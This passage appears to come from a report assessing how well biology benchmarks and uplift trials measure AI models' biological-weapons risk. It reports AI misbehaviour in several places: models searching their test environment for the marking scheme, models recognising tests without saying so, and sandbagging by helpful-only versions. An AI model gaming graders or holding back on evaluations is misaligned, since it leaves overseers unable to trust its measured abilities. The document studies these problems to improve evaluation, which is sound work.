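Evaluators should also state how much a score could vary by chance. Meta uses bootstrapping, in which a computer repeatedly draws questions from the test at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score to see how widely the results spread. Meta points out that this range combines uncertainty from the limited number of questions with uncertainty from the model, which may answer the same question differently each time. Running the test more times reduces only the second kind. Reflection AI ran a 107-question version of VCT three times, but a score of 52% on 107 questions has a margin of error of nine or ten points either way, regardless of the number of runs. The leading models were only a few points apart, so the differences among them could be due to chance, but their lead of about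 30 points over the experts is well outside that margin.

### Why virologists score 22%

Specialists who answered questions in their own fields and could search the internet averaged only 22.1%, in large part because the marking gives no credit for a partly correct answer. As an illustration, if every question had six statements and a virologist judged each one correctly 78% of the time, the chance of getting all six right would be 0.78^6, or about 22%. A model that judged each statement correctly 87% of the time would score 43%, close to o3's 43.8%. So a model could about double the experts' score by being nine percentage points more accurate on each statement. These figures are rough because they treat the judgements as independent, which judgements about the same experiment are not.

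The questions are also very hard. Ho and Berg note that they are so specialised that they approach the limits of what experts agree on. Some "mistakes" may be reasonable disagreements with the question writer. The marking can't fully explain the low scores, because biologists also do badly in a different format. On World-Class Biology, another SecureBio set, which asks for written answers to research problems, biologists with PhDs averaged less than 14%.

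Virologists at work can look at the sample, ask a colleague, and try something else the next day, but they can't do any of this during the test. A model that beats them on VCT is therefore better than a typical specialist at diagnosing someone else's experiment from a prepared description. That ability is useful, and a beginner with nobody to ask might benefit from it a lot.

A high VCT score doesn't make the model a better virologist. Each problem was described by an expert who already understood it and knew what to include, which a beginner could not do. Cai calls VCT limited because it tests only a single exchange. A real user would have to act on the advice, report what happened and ask again. o3 also got more than half of the questions at least partly wrong, and a beginner would have trouble telling which ones.

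Reflection AI's model, Beam, beat the expert reference score on all four written biology tests that the company ran. The company also gave a pre-release version to ten people with no scientific background and asked them to plan a difficult laboratory project in five hours. Nine of them scored zero. Beam refuses many dangerous requests, which might partly explain the zeros, but eight of ten people who used Kimi K3, which refuses far fewer, also scored zero. Twenty people are too few to measure a small effect, but enough to show that a model can do better than experts on a written test and still leave most beginners without a usable plan.

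VCT scores have gone up since 2025, but the published figures don't allow an exact comparison. Cai reports that GPT-4o matched the median virologist, and o3 then reached 43.8%. A July 2026 revision of the test has 279 questions, 107 of which need no image. Reflection AI tested 13 open-weight models on those 107, and the best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, against 21.1% for experts. o3's score came from the original questions, including the ones with images, so the difference of about 13 points does not measure progress. Reflection AI tested no closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and the best of them may score higher.

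High-scoring models have become more widely available. In June 2025, the model with the highest known score was closed, so its developer could monitor and block users. By November 2026, several models that anyone can download scored above 50% on similar questions.

### How close the tests come to the threat

A test can bear little resemblance to the threat because its subject is harmless or because its task is unlike anything an attacker would have to do. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has a dangerous-sounding subject but an unrealistic task. Its biology part consists of 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing would score about 25%. Ho and Berg compare many of the questions to a science quiz and suggest this is because the test's makers wanted to help developers remove hazardous knowledge from models, not to imitate laboratory work. WMDP measures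 whether a model knows facts related to misuse, many of which an attacker could find in a textbook.

LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, has 2,457 questions in eight categories about the tasks that research requires, including reading figures, working with DNA sequences and checking protocols. Announcing the test, Rodriques (2024) complained that most scientific evaluations measured knowledge. The tasks in LAB-Bench are closer to what a scientist does, but FutureHouse did not design them to measure dangerous abilities. In one part, the model must find an error that has been inserted into a published protocol. Ho and Berg doubt that invented errors resemble real ones, and they point out that an attacker could simply read the correct protocol. By mid-2025, models had largely saturated both LAB-Bench and WMDP, which means that their scores had become too high to tell them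 apart.

SecureBio has since built two companions to VCT with the same all-or-nothing marking. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine laboratory knowledge, while the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers work with pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use as weapons. Reflection AI ran both on its 13 models, along with World-Class Biology and the text-only part of VCT:

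| Test | Questions | Expert reference score | Best of 13 models | Beam's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT (routine molecular biology) | 200 | 33%, above the median expert | 59.3% | 8th |
| World-Class Biology (advanced research problems) | 96 | 14%, above the average expert | 47.9% | 8th |
| VCT, text-only (virology troubleshooting) | 107 | 21.1%, experts' score | 56.4% | joint 3rd |
| HPCT (pathogens of concern) | 100 | 31%, above the median expert | 61% | 1st |

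The best model score on HPCT is about as high as the best on MBCT, and the expert reference scores are also similar. If models lacked the particular knowledge that dangerous work requires, they should score lower on HPCT, whose subject is closer to weapons. The tests may differ in difficulty for other reasons, but the most likely explanation is that general laboratory knowledge carries over to dangerous organisms. In that case, a developer would find it hard to build a model that is good at molecular biology but useless for work with pathogens.

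The last column shows why reporting a single test can mislead. Beam ranked first on HPCT and eighth on two of the other tests, so a developer could make it look ahead of or behind other models by choosing which results to publish.

All of these tests use written questions. ABC-Bench instead gives an AI agent software tools and three tasks that correspond to steps on a possible route to obtaining a hazardous DNA sequence: designing pieces of DNA, getting past a safeguard on commercial DNA orders, and programming a laboratory robot. Human experts averaged 33%, 22% and 20% on these tasks, while the best models scored 100%, 78% and 100%. Three models refused every attempt at the safeguard task, so they have no score for it. Liu and colleagues think the models scored lower on that task because there is no published method to follow, and conclude that models apply established methods better than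 they invent new ones.

They also tested one of the tasks in a real laboratory. An older model, o4-mini, wrote the code for a robot to assemble a harmless piece of DNA, while a person passed on photographs of the equipment and any error messages. This worked in all three experiments. The simulation had understated the model's ability; it did better in the laboratory, probably because it kept receiving error messages until the code ran. This is stronger evidence than a written answer, although the procedure was standard and the person supplied the materials and prepared the equipment.

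Different teams can get different scores on ABC-Bench for reasons unrelated to the models. Liu and colleagues award partial credit, whereas Reflection AI passed an attempt at the DNA design task only if it met all four criteria, so Beam's 82% on that task can't be compared with Liu and colleagues' scores. Reflection AI had a jury of three AI models grade the safeguard task, although Liu and colleagues recommend using programs to check results wherever possible. The two tasks that Reflection AI ran have only ten DNA sequences each. The company also noticed that some models, including its own, searched their test environment for the marking scheme. They found nothing useful, but a model that did find it could score highly without the ability the task is meant to measure.

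Newer tests are designed to reflect the messiness of real research. In *LifeSciBench*, a set of 750 expert-written tasks from OpenAI and Tacit Labs, Liu, Ho and colleagues argue that most biology benchmarks test narrow knowledge, while real work is often ambiguous. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, which has 100 routine tasks. OpenAI built it from real experiments with Ligo, an enzyme-design company, according to DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news article. The model has to interpret raw evidence, such as microscope images and instrument readings. OpenAI reports improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, and also describes where models still fall short.

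BioBasicsBench covers ordinary biology, so its subject matter is further from the threat than HPCT's. But it tests whether models can interpret photographs of experiments, which VCT mostly does not. Sceptics say that beginners cannot recognise what they are seeing in the laboratory. A model that could read a photograph of a failed experiment would remove part of that obstacle, although the beginner would still have to photograph the right thing.

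Choosing what to do next seems to be harder for models than interpreting what has happened. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to LAB-Bench, tested AI agents on 20 decision points from the records of real laboratories. The agents received everything the scientists had known at the time and had to propose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When given a one-sentence hint, they often showed that they had the necessary knowledge, which suggests that an expert who could supply the hint would get much more out of them than a beginner who couldn't. Reilly and colleagues marked the agents against what the laboratory had decided, though another choice might sometimes have been just as good.

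### Which companies run which tests

In June 2025 Ho and Berg reviewed what eight AI developers had published about their biological testing. Benchmarks made up four of Anthropic's ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4, two of OpenAI's four for o3 and o4-mini, and four of Google DeepMind's five for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the others were uplift trials, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, or written answers marked by people. Meta said that it had tested Llama 4 but gave almost no detail. Ho and Berg found no sign that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had published anything about whether they tested for biological risk.

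The uneven reporting made companies hard to compare. For example, Anthropic had run an uplift trial on planning a biological attack, but nobody outside OpenAI could say how o4-mini would have done in it. Only Anthropic stated what score on a particular test would count as dangerous. Ho and Berg considered the VCT benchmark much more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench.

Ho and Berg mainly criticise the tests for what they leave out. Written questions don't test hands-on skill, and hardly any of the evaluations covered access to a laboratory and equipment, which are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. A sceptic who thinks these are the real obstacles has no reason to change their mind because of a VCT score. But Ho and Berg don't fully agree with the sceptics. They note that virologists do not seem to rank hands-on skill far above other obstacles, and that many people already have access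 to laboratories. They conclude that the tests make it plausible that AI could help amateurs develop biological weapons, but do not provide strong evidence of it.

Since then, competitors have published scores for models from two of the companies that had published nothing, Alibaba and DeepSeek. In May 2026 Meta published results for its programming model, Code World Model, on WMDP, parts of LAB-Bench, VCT, MBCT, HPCT and its own private tests. It also ran these tests on an Alibaba model and an OpenAI model. Reflection AI's comparison from November included models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. These scores don't show whether Alibaba and DeepSeek do any testing themselves.

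Meta and Reflection AI each used the scores mainly to assess whether their model adds to the risk from models already available. A new model can pass this comparison no matter how dangerous the existing models are.

OpenAI has moved towards tests of research ability. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes several that he had not seen before. For Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. No model could have found or memorised these results, but relying on unpublished work keeps the test very small. In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to develop new computational methods for predicting, for instance, how stable a protein is, and the methods are scored separately for accuracy and novelty. In a third test, from Sequitur Research,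 the model carries out as much as it can of a simulated laboratory project with harmless organisms. OpenAI describes all three tests as exploratory.

These tests matter more for the threat from experts than from beginners, since someone who wants to reproduce a known pathogen has little need for an original hypothesis. The tests are also further than HPCT from any specific route to harm, because OpenAI is trying to detect a general ability that might lead to dangers nobody has yet listed.

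### Tests for biological design tools

None of the question sets would work on a biological design tool. A tool that outputs protein sequences cannot explain why an experiment failed, and its output can't be marked against an answer key as a multiple-choice answer can. The evaluator has to find out whether the sequence would do anything. Making and testing it in a laboratory would show this, but if the function is harmful, the evaluator would be making something dangerous. The evaluator can instead use other software to predict what the sequence would do.

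The same difficulty arises when a chatbot writes a sequence, and safeguard evaluations don't address it. For example, SecureBio's refusal benchmark, BioTIER, counts an answer that addresses a dangerous request as a failure to refuse, even if the answer is wrong or incomplete. That is sensible for a test of refusals, but it doesn't measure whether the answer would have been useful.

In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured refusal and function separately. They sent 631 requests for harmful proteins to 32 general language models. For each response, software checked whether the model had complied, whether the output resembled a natural protein, and whether a classifier predicted it would be harmful. The share of requests that passed all the checks ranged from 0% to 50.7%, with a median of 11.4%.

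A model's refusal rate barely predicted the share of requests on which it passed all the checks. The rank correlation between the two was −0.05, where −1 would mean that models that refuse more always produce fewer harmful-looking sequences, and 0 means no consistent relationship. One model refused 42% of the requests and another refused none, yet both passed all the checks on about 24% of requests. A model's ability to write plausible proteins mattered more. Among the ten models that never refused, the share ranged from 0% to 24.4%, and the low shares reflect limited ability rather than caution.

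A very high refusal rate is informative, unlike a middling one. The five models that refused more than 90% of requests all scored 1.1% or below. Among the other 27, models that refused more tended to produce more harmful-looking sequences, because the models that refused some of the time were also more capable on average. These opposite patterns nearly cancel out in the overall correlation.

The results also depend on the software's reliability. Quan and colleagues stress that their measure is a computational proxy, and that passing the checks does not show that a protein could be made or would work. No laboratory result supports the ranking of the models. In models with a combined rate of at least 1%, the classifier labelled a median of 95% of the outputs it received as harmful. It therefore removed little, and the differences between models came mostly from whether the output looked like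 a natural protein.

Quan and colleagues tested language models, so their figures don't describe specialised design tools, which may be much better at the same work. Users may also combine the two, as Moulange expects, and Cai reports that AI models are making tools such as AlphaFold easier to use. Separate tests could show that the language model designs proteins badly and that beginners can't operate the design tool, but miss what a beginner could do with both. SecureBio has a set of tests for the combination, called ABLE.

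## Can a low score rule the danger out, and can a high score establish it?

A rule-out is the inference from a low score that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and a rule-in is the inference from a high score that it has one. Ho and Berg think a low score is good evidence that a model adds little biological risk, but they call a high score "highly ambiguous". A short calculation shows how the same test can support a rule-out well and a rule-in hardly at all.

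### How far a score should move an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of danger after the result = odds of danger before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that a dangerous model would get this result, divided by the chance that a harmless one would.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25) that its new model is dangerous, meaning that it gives attackers material uplift. Any other model counts as harmless. Suppose also that dangerous models score high on a certain test 95% of the time, and that harmless models do so 60% of the time, because a model can answer hard virology questions and still fail to get a beginner through the work.

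If the model scores high, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.40, a probability of 28%. If it scores low, the ratio is 0.05/0.40, or one eighth. The odds fall to 0.031, a probability of 3%.

Counting gives the same result. Of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and 800 harmless. High scores would go to 190 dangerous models and 480 harmless ones, so most high scorers would be harmless. Only 10 dangerous models would score low, along with 320 harmless ones.

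The low score is this reassuring only if the evaluators drew out the model's full ability. If weak elicitation lets dangerous models score low 30% of the time instead of 5%, the ratio for a low score becomes 0.30/0.40, and the probability that the model is dangerous falls only from 20% to 16%, even though the company sees the same score.

| Chance of danger before the test (illustrative) | After a high score | After a low score | After a low score with weak elicitation |
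|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 28% | 3% | 16% |
| 60% | 70% | 16% | 53% |

The figure in the left-hand column has to come from outside the test, mostly from arguments about who wants to attack, what stops them and whether AI removes the obstacle. A sceptic who starts at 2% and a worried person who starts at 60% can agree completely about the test, see the same high score, and end up at 3% and 70% without either making a mistake. So theoretical arguments and test scores are both inputs to the same estimate, though people often present them as rivals.

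The 95% and the 60% also have to come from argument. Nobody has measured such rates, because that would require a set of models already known to be dangerous or harmless. In his essay for SecureBio, Götting calls theoretical arguments "load bearing", and without them a score has no implications for risk.

Several high scores are stronger evidence of danger than one only if they are at least partly independent. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model beat the experts on all four written tests. If four such results were independent, each would multiply the odds by 1.6, and together they would raise the estimate from 20% to 61%. But METR notes that scores on many benchmarks appear highly correlated across domains, so a harmless model that does well on one will probably do well on the others. If the scores always rose and fell together, four high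 scores would raise the estimate only to 28%, the same as one.

### What weakens a low score

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but never an upper bound. A model that fails a task might have succeeded with better prompts, tools or training, and evaluators have no principled way to check that they have found the best ones.

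The main example of a misleadingly low score comes from cybersecurity. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of a common type. Another team gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. The model is now old, but the example shows how badly wrong someone could be in using a low score to rule out a capability.

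Taken strictly, this objection would make every rule-out worthless, which Götting doesn't accept. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a low score can be strong evidence that an ability is absent even though it can't prove it, as the example with a 5% miss rate shows. Barnett and Thiergart also concede that, for misuse, evaluators don't have to find everything a model could do, as long as they are better than attackers at drawing out its abilities.

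That condition is much easier to meet for some threats than for others. Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators to outdo amateurs but perhaps not a well-funded state. Evaluators can also have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, or the ability to train it further on dangerous tasks. Those advantages mostly disappear when a developer lets anyone download the model, because attackers can then make the same changes with no deadline. A low score is therefore better evidence about a closed model and a lone amateur than about a downloadable model and a government laboratory.

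Evaluators often have little time. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for only a week, from 2 to 9 April. The model also refused so many tasks in one set that SecureBio could conclude little from the rest. Developers try to avoid refusals by testing a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports some biology tests that were run on an earlier helpful-only version. Anthropic had not directly compared this version with the final model, though it expected their dangerous abilities to be similar.

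Another difficulty is that models can often recognise a test. The June system card reports significant rates of such awareness and says the model does not always put it into words, so evaluators who look for it only in the model's written reasoning will miss some cases. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card for an earlier model, quotes a similar finding by Anthropic. It agrees with Anthropic that awareness was not yet distorting the results much, but predicts that later models will recognise tests more often and mention it less.

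Recognising a test does not in itself lower a score, but a model that recognises one might perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. This could happen without any scheming by the model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a paper co-written by British government researchers, warns that developers could cause it by accident. For example, they might train a model to stop refusing openly, only for it to give deliberately poor answers instead. Or they might try to remove dangerous knowledge with a method that only hides it.

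Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) says that the helpful-only version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, as its predecessor had. Anthropic does not think this significantly affected its conclusions.

Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the experts' average, so underperforming on a few questions could not have made it look weak. Underperformance matters much more when a company treats a model's weakness as evidence of safety. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the rare specialists needed to develop a novel weapon, partly because the model had few original ideas and poor strategic judgement. A model that was holding back could show much the same weaknesses. Anthropic has no evidence that this happened, and its monitoring of the model in internal use found no sandbagging.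 But the company had already called the same conclusion about Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models, so it has less room for error here than on the virology test.

Developers also have reasons to prefer a low score. Ho and Berg note that a finding of danger brings extra safety work, which gives a company an incentive to test or report too little. Götting expects the incentive to grow as company policies and regulations attach consequences to scores. He finds it easy to imagine a firm suppressing its model's performance on a test while the underlying ability keeps growing. Neither source names a company that has done this. A company could also keep a score low without cheating, by no longer trying new prompts once the score was comfortably low. An outsider would struggle to distinguish that from an honest failure to find more. Because of the incentive to underreport, Ho and Berg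 suggest placing more trust in tests by third parties.

Safeguards weaken a company's incentive to deny that its model has dangerous capabilities, because a company that already blocks dangerous requests loses little by admitting that its model can answer them. Anthropic's June system card calls the question of whether a model has crossed a threshold "less load-bearing" when the necessary protections exist.

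Even when a low score rules out danger, it does so only for the model tested. Companies have hoped to extend that conclusion to the next model by looking for milder abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones and give some warning. Barnett and Thiergart call the assumption that this warning will come poorly supported. The dangerous abilities might follow the milder ones before the next test, or a single improvement in training might produce both at once.

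### What weakens a high score

A high score can mislead because harmless models can get one too. In the example, 60% of the harmless models did. Anything that raises this percentage makes a high score weaker evidence of danger, even if the test scores dangerous models accurately.

One cause is leakage, when a test's answers end up in a model's training data. If leakage raised the share of harmless models scoring high from 60% to 80%, a high score would raise the estimate from 20% to 23% instead of 28%. Test makers try to prevent leakage by keeping some questions private. They also put a unique string of characters in their files, so that developers can filter the files out of training data and anyone can check whether a model has memorised them.

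When test questions are kept private, outsiders can't inspect them. Götting observes that this problem is worst for the tests closest to a real threat, because publishing their questions could help an attacker. He suggests sharing them privately with auditors. This helps somewhat, but readers of a published score still have to trust the people who have seen the questions.

A model can also score well by exploiting patterns in the test. In a badly written exam, for instance, the longest answer might usually be right, and a candidate who noticed would pass without knowing the subject. Chan and colleagues describe a similar problem in biology, where models can solve some tasks about genetic sequences with simple statistics, such as a sequence's length or how often each chemical letter occurs in it. The same benchmark may therefore test biological understanding in one model and only simple pattern-matching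 in another, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

The most serious problem is that the test differs from the work an attacker would do. Barnett and Thiergart say that if a model answers 60% of a set of questions correctly, evaluators can expect it to do about as well on other questions from the same set. But an attacker's problems do not come from that set, so the prediction could be wrong in either direction. An attacker might face obstacles that the test leaves out, or might find a use for the model that the evaluators never considered.

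Automatic marking can further weaken the link between a test score and real danger. Anthropic plans to drop one of its three automated tests of whether a model can help with known biological weapons, because it increasingly doubts that the results show whether a design would work. The marking program may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would have no biological function, so a dangerous model can fail the test and a harmless one can pass.

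Usefulness may also not rise in proportion to scores. Götting compares biology to programming, where AI agents improved steadily on tests and then spread very quickly once they were good enough for everyday work. Biology might have a similar threshold, but nobody knows what score would mark it, so a gain of five points could make no practical difference or a large one.

### When low scores stop occurring

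For several years, company safety assessments relied mainly on low scores to rule out danger. Models scored below experts, so companies could reasonably argue that a system worse than a virologist at virology would not turn an amateur into one, which is called an inability argument. Buck Shlegeris, an evaluations researcher, predicted in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that "inability arguments will fail over the next year".

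Leading AI models have largely overtaken experts on written biology tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that experts scored 60.5% on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, while o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 all scored between 86% and 88%. SecureBio has since published a dashboard covering more than three years and models from nine companies, which also shows the leading models scoring above experts. Cai calls many biology tests "pretty much saturated", and METR adds that models now seem to beat most new benchmarks within months.

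A test can stop being useful for ruling out danger long before any model scores 100%. Anthropic treats a score on the Virology Capabilities Test as notable if it matches the experts' 22.1%. Its recent models score between 55% and 59%, so the outcome is clear before anyone runs the test, even though the models still get more than 40% of the questions wrong. The test also ranks these models inconsistently. Mythos 5 beat Claude Opus 5 by 59% to 55% on Anthropic's updated version of the test, but Opus 5 led by 59% to 56% on the old version. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful.

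Suppose that 99% of dangerous models and 97% of harmless ones now score high. By Bayes' rule, a high score then leaves the estimated probability that a model is dangerous at about 20%, where it started. A low score would still cut the estimate to 8%, but a company would rarely see one. Only 26 models in 1,000 would score low, compared with 330 in the original example.

This also explains why a company may say that a high score proves little and yet become much more worried after seeing one. Suppose last year's model scored low on the original test, which left its estimated danger at 3%. If this year's model scores high on the same test, its estimate is 28%. The high score itself accounts for only eight of the 25 percentage points between them, and the other 17 come from losing the reassurance that a low score used to give. METR describes the same change when it says that many benchmarks in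 2025 stopped giving a clear "no", although they still didn't give a clear "yes".

Small and old models still get low scores, and for them the inference from a low score to low danger is as good as it ever was. Some questions also remain hard for the best models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), applied item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. The report found that many tasks no longer provide information, but a set of difficult ones still distinguishes between models. Recent gains were mostly on difficult tasks that theory links to real-world risk. That is a reason to keep testing, though the link between those tasks and the risk again rests on argument rather than measurement.

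### Would harder tests help?

Righetti (2024) pointed out in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* that a model that failed the tests of the time was probably safe, but one that passed was not necessarily dangerous. Companies responded to each pass by writing a slightly harder test. Righetti feared that models would eventually pass every available test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify expensive precautions. He wanted evaluators to first ask what result would convince people that a model was dangerous, then build a test that could produce it.

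Bayes' rule supports him, but it also shows that a harder test is worse at ruling danger out. Suppose 50% of dangerous models pass a much harder test, and only 5% of harmless ones do. A pass raises the estimated probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 71%, compared with 28% for the easier test. A fail lowers it only to 12%, because half of the dangerous models fail too. An evaluator who wants to be able both to establish danger and to rule it out therefore needs easy tests as well as hard ones.

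Evaluators can make a test harder by making it more like the whole job. Liu and colleagues recommend giving the model the tools that real users would have and choosing tasks that match successive steps on a route to harm. Evaluators could then estimate the model's chance of completing the entire sequence, instead of averaging its scores on unrelated questions. Such a test represents the real threat better, but only for the steps that take place on a computer.

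The sceptics' objection about laboratory access and manual skill therefore still stands, even against the harder test. Passing that test is convincing evidence that a model is dangerous only because so few harmless models pass. But if a model is harmless because its users can't do the physical work, making it better at biology does not make it dangerous, and it can pass any test on a computer while remaining harmless. For someone who holds this view, a harmless model is almost as likely to pass as a dangerous one, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and no computer test, however hard, should change their mind.

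Sceptics have to be consistent too. If high scores are uninformative because the real obstacles are physical, then so were the low scores of earlier years. Anyone who was reassured by those low scores has to be at least slightly more worried now that scores have risen. The sceptics' position also assumes that the physical obstacles are as hard as they believe and that AI cannot help people overcome them, which computer tests cannot check.

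Righetti proposed an uplift trial in which non-experts would each get $50,000, a simple laboratory and perhaps three months to complete a relatively harmless biological project from start to finish, including buying the equipment. He could imagine experts and officials accepting that a model was dangerous if it made a large difference to the results. But he admitted that people would still argue about who counts as a non-expert and whether a 5% success rate would be alarming enough to act on.

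## Do high scores carry over to people working in a laboratory?

Righetti soon helped run a trial much like the one he had proposed. In the summer of 2025, Active Site gave 153 beginners eight weeks in a laboratory, about half of them with AI and the rest with only the internet. Other researchers had already tested whether AI helped people with written tasks, and in one of those trials nearly the same models made beginners several times as accurate. The laboratory trial did not show that AI helped beginners complete the work.

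### Trials on paper tasks

The early trials asked people to plan an attack or gather information, but not to carry out a plan. In 2024 RAND compared planning with and without a language model. Longterm Wiki's *Is EA Biosecurity Work Limited to Restricting LLM Biological Use?* reports no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. The site's own AI checker could not confirm its figures for the number of teams or the length of the study, but the result is consistent with RAND's published conclusion. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on the Active Site trial, notes that OpenAI's 2024 trial was also limited to text. Both trials are mostly of historical interest now, because developers have replaced the models several times since. Anthropic has also run trials on acquiring biological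 weapons.

A more recent trial set much harder problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), most of them from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, gave 57 novices eight sets of biology tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and ABC-Bench. Ten novices with no scientific background worked through written questions for two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47 had a technical background and could program. Most of them did one long task each, with or without AI, and the longest allowed up to 13 hours. AI users could choose among several models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and compare the answers.

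Novices with AI got about 17% of the answers right, against 5% for novices with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The ratio of the two percentages is about 3.4. On the Virology Capabilities Test, AI raised the novices' score from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the experts' 22.2%. Novices with AI also beat experts on two of the three other tests with expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while Zhang and colleagues meant to give novices ample time, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to the experts.

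AI gave no advantage on one set of tasks, a long virology design problem, where people scored 58% without it and 53% with it. Everyone had received the published paper the problem was based on, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of what AI could add. If so, part of the uplift on the other tasks came from AI helping people find the right source, and an attacker who already had that source would gain less. The result is not very reliable, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

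The models often scored higher alone than novices did with AI. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the best model scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench the figures were 60.5% and 42.2%. The clearest exception was a general test called Humanity's Last Exam, on which people with AI scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%. But that result may be unreliable, because a few participants had found the test's questions online and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on it early.

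Adding a person to a model may have lowered the score because beginners who know enough to doubt an answer, but not enough to check it, sometimes reject correct ones. Most AI users (83%) tried to check what the models told them, and those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. Beginners were also poor judges of their own work. When people with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for people without it. A confident mistake that loses marks in a written test might lead to weeks of work on the wrong approach in a laboratory.

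### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues recruited people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Four-fifths were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

Participants came in for 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Both groups took safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, but received no other training. The organisers gave them a goal for each task, and they had to find a procedure themselves, choose materials from an inventory that also contained useless ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked, but could not ask anyone for help or study the tasks at home.

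The AI group could use any current model from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including o3 and, for about the last two weeks of the trial, GPT-5. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial measured how much the models could help without those restrictions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

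Three of the five tasks made up the core sequence, which stood in for making a virus from its genetic code: keeping human cells alive over several generations, joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The other two were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and an exercise in measuring RNA. Hong and colleagues deliberately designed the tasks so that the products of one did not feed into the next.

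Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered completion of the whole core sequence as the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The table compares these results with the success rates Hong and colleagues had assumed when deciding how many people to recruit. The observed rates for individual tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial.

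| Task | Assumed, internet only | Assumed, with AI | Observed, internet only | Observed, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Cloning and virus production turned out to be far harder than the planners had expected. They had also assumed that AI would raise success at cloning, much of which involves reading DNA sequences and choosing the right materials, by 27 percentage points, but it added nothing. AI helped more than expected with cell culture, which requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether cells are healthy. The planners had assumed a gain of only five points there, and the AI group did better by more than 13 (68.8% against 55.3%).

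This result counts somewhat against the view that AI helps with information but not with practical work. But it doesn't show that AI taught anyone manual skill. More than half of the internet group also succeeded at cell culture, so beginners can evidently learn much of this supposedly tacit skill from videos. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The gain in cell culture is uncertain because its P value was 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger (80% against 62.5%) and statistically significant (P = 0.025). That comparison is less trustworthy because it leaves people out after random assignment, and someone whose cells keep dying may be more likely to stop coming. Still, the AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, so it probably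 did get some help from the AI.

### What nine completions can show

For the core sequence, Hong and colleagues report P = 0.759 from a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time. So the trial gives no evidence that AI helped people finish. It also gives little evidence that AI did not help, because only nine people in total finished.

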